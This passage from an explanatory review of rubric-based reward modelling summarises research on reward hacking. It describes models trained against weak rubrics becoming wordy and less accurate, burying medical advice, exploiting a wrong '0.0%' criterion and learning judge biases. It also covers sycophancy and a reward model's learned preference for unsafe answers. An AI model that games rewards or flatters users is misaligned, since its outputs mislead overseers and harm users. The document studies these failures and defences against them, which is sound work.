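The objection is right about what a rubric should reward, but developers can't deliberately leave out an influence they don't know about. In the audit, a company that had never tested length might have kept the criterion "explains why the repair works" because annotators said they valued it. If the judge gave higher marks to longer explanations, the company would have unintentionally trained its model to be wordy.

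The preference against refusals on Arena, where refusing was associated with a 31-point lower win rate, is a real example. Movva and colleagues read the pairs with the strongest values of this feature and found that one response had usually been right to refuse a toxic request, while the other often contained unsafe content. They reversed the labels on up to 1,000 of these pairs, so that the refusal counted as preferred, and trained a small reward model on the relabeled data.

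On the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, relabelling raised accuracy from 8.9% to 46.2%. The reported 37% improvement is this gain in percentage points. Guessing would score 25%, so training on the original labels had made the model prefer unsafe answers. Changes in accuracy on the rest of the test were within the margin of error. Relabelling removed the preference for unsafe answers, but the model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong, so it was not reliable.

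Reversing every vote against a refusal would have been a mistake, since people have good reason to dislike refusals of harmless requests. Movva and colleagues could target the harmful cases because they had a description of the preference and could read the response pairs behind it. The same correction also changed Arena's chatbot rankings, moving 16 of 30 models by at least 50 points on its rating scale.

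Developers can make similar corrections to a rubric's weights. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, turned Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into 329 criteria and used 89 of them in a weighted reward. They estimated the weights from rankings by language models and found that the reward encouraged sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Because a model may agree with a user who is right, they measured sycophancy by comparing the model's answer with its answers to the same prompt without the user's opinion. After they penalised sycophancy, the trained models' answers depended much less on users' stated opinions, even on topics left out of training. The rankings came from models, so the study shows how to correct an unwanted incentive but not which ones human votes contain.

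Removing one influence can strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a penalty on length. Its responses became shorter, but it expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly. Training without the penalty caused neither problem. Cues such as length and confidence tend to occur together, and a model that can no longer gain reward from one may rely more on the other. Lamparth and colleagues prove that checks on a fixed set of existing responses can't reliably detect this. A developer who leaves length out of a rubric should therefore measure confidence, accuracy and flattery in the responses the model gives after training.

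### Unfaithful and incomplete rubrics

A rubric is *unfaithful* if it misdescribes how annotators judge and *incomplete* if it omits something that affects their judgments. The rubric in the audit was probably both, because the criterion "Explains why the repair works" misdescribed how these annotators judged, and length was missing.

If the annotators don't use a criterion, the company should delete it from its description of them, although it may still want that quality in a training rubric. If the description omits something that influences them, as length does, the company should add it and then decide separately whether to reward it.

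A rubric can also capture everything that influences annotators' judgments and still be incomplete as a standard for training. If the annotators can't recognise dangerous repair advice, a faithful list of those influences won't include "is accurate". A model trained on that list could give dangerous advice and still get full marks. The company wants safe advice, so it has to add the criterion even if the annotators' votes don't reflect it.

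*Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), which examines medical benchmarks, makes a similar distinction between rubrics that omit a requirement implied by the prompt and criteria that grade the wrong thing. A rubric can also contain the right criteria with the wrong weights. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, report that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics gave more weight to requirements that a panel considered less essential. GPT-5.5 simulated the panel's experts, so some of these cases may be disagreements between a model and the people who wrote the rubrics.

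### How models exploit weak rubrics

Gaps in a rubric become more serious when it is used as a reward. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical questions with a fairly accurate judge. Three stronger models then compared its answers with those of the original model. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they followed the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged without them.

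The trained model's answers became about 1 point more complete on a seven-point scale, but 0.9 points less accurate and 2.9 points less concise. The rubrics help explain this pattern. About 90% of their weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% went to checking for errors or unwanted content. Listing what an answer should include is much easier than listing every way it could go wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test whether rebalancing the weights would fix this, and they used only models as judges.

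Even when every criterion in a rubric is sensible, the way the rubric combines them can make its scores diverge from people's judgments. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, training on medical rubrics raised a model's score on the usual detailed criteria from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria from physicians, which test whether the answer gets the main decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, including one that the advice to seek care should not be buried in text.

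The cause was partly the weighted sum, which lets a model make up for a missed decision by satisfying easier items. In tests on the untrained model's answers, naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Grouping the same criteria, and giving credit only when an answer met every criterion in a group, recovered about a third of the loss. An audit of a training rubric should therefore include deleting the most important part of a good answer and checking that the score falls sharply.

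Models can also exploit a criterion that is wrong. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested generated rubrics on questions that the supplied evidence couldn't answer. One question asked for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19. The documents reported no trials of prevention, but the generated rubric gave full credit for "0.0%", as if a lack of evidence meant a probability of zero. An answer written to exploit the rubric scored 100, while an honest answer that the probability couldn't be worked out scored 36.

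Across 150 such tasks, a model exploited between 8% and 26% of the rubrics, depending on which of eleven models had written them. The rates also depend heavily on which checker grades the answers. Three versions of the checker gave rates of 33%, 76% and 67% for the same 45 rubrics and answers. Comparing the models that wrote the rubrics is therefore more informative than any single rate.

Even a good rubric can't prevent exploitation if the judge applies it badly. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave judges biases, such as a preference for answers that praise themselves, and models in training often learned to exploit those biases. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tracked the same problem without planting a bias. On medical questions, scores from the training judge kept rising,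 while scores from a stronger judge peaked about 240 steps into training and then fell.

Their remedy was to drop a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that the model couldn't rely on any one of them for reward. On science questions, the stronger judge gave an average score late in training of 57.4% when they dropped about half of the criteria and 50.4% when they dropped none. Scores still fell from their peak, so the method slows exploitation but doesn't stop it.

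Developers can also look for gaps in a rubric before training begins. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish criteria that a rubric omits from criteria that it states too vaguely. If a rubric checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France, an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. A wrong definition of convergence can pass if the rubric requires a definition but doesn't state what a correct one must contain.

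The RubricArmor system searches for such failures in up to seven rounds. One model writes an answer that satisfies every criterion but has a serious flaw, and a separate judge confirms the flaw. Another model then revises the rubric. The system keeps the revision only if the flawed answer now loses marks and a reviewer finds the other valid criteria intact.

Averaged over nine test sets, the revised rubrics identified the better of two responses 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written directly from the prompt. The number of criteria barely grew, from 4.4 to 4.7 per rubric, on the test set where the researchers report it, so the gain came mostly from better criteria. Accuracy reached only 71.7% when the attacking model described possible flaws instead of writing out flawed answers. In training, RubricArmor's rubrics gave the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons. However,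 models confirmed the flaws, so a mistake by the judge could end up in the rubric.

A developer with a rubric derived from human choices could run the same attack and show annotators the resulting flawed answers alongside ordinary ones. If the annotators reject an answer that meets every criterion, the rubric is missing something they attend to. If they choose it despite a dangerous error, the rubric may describe them accurately, and the developer will have to decide for itself to add a criterion that penalizes the error.
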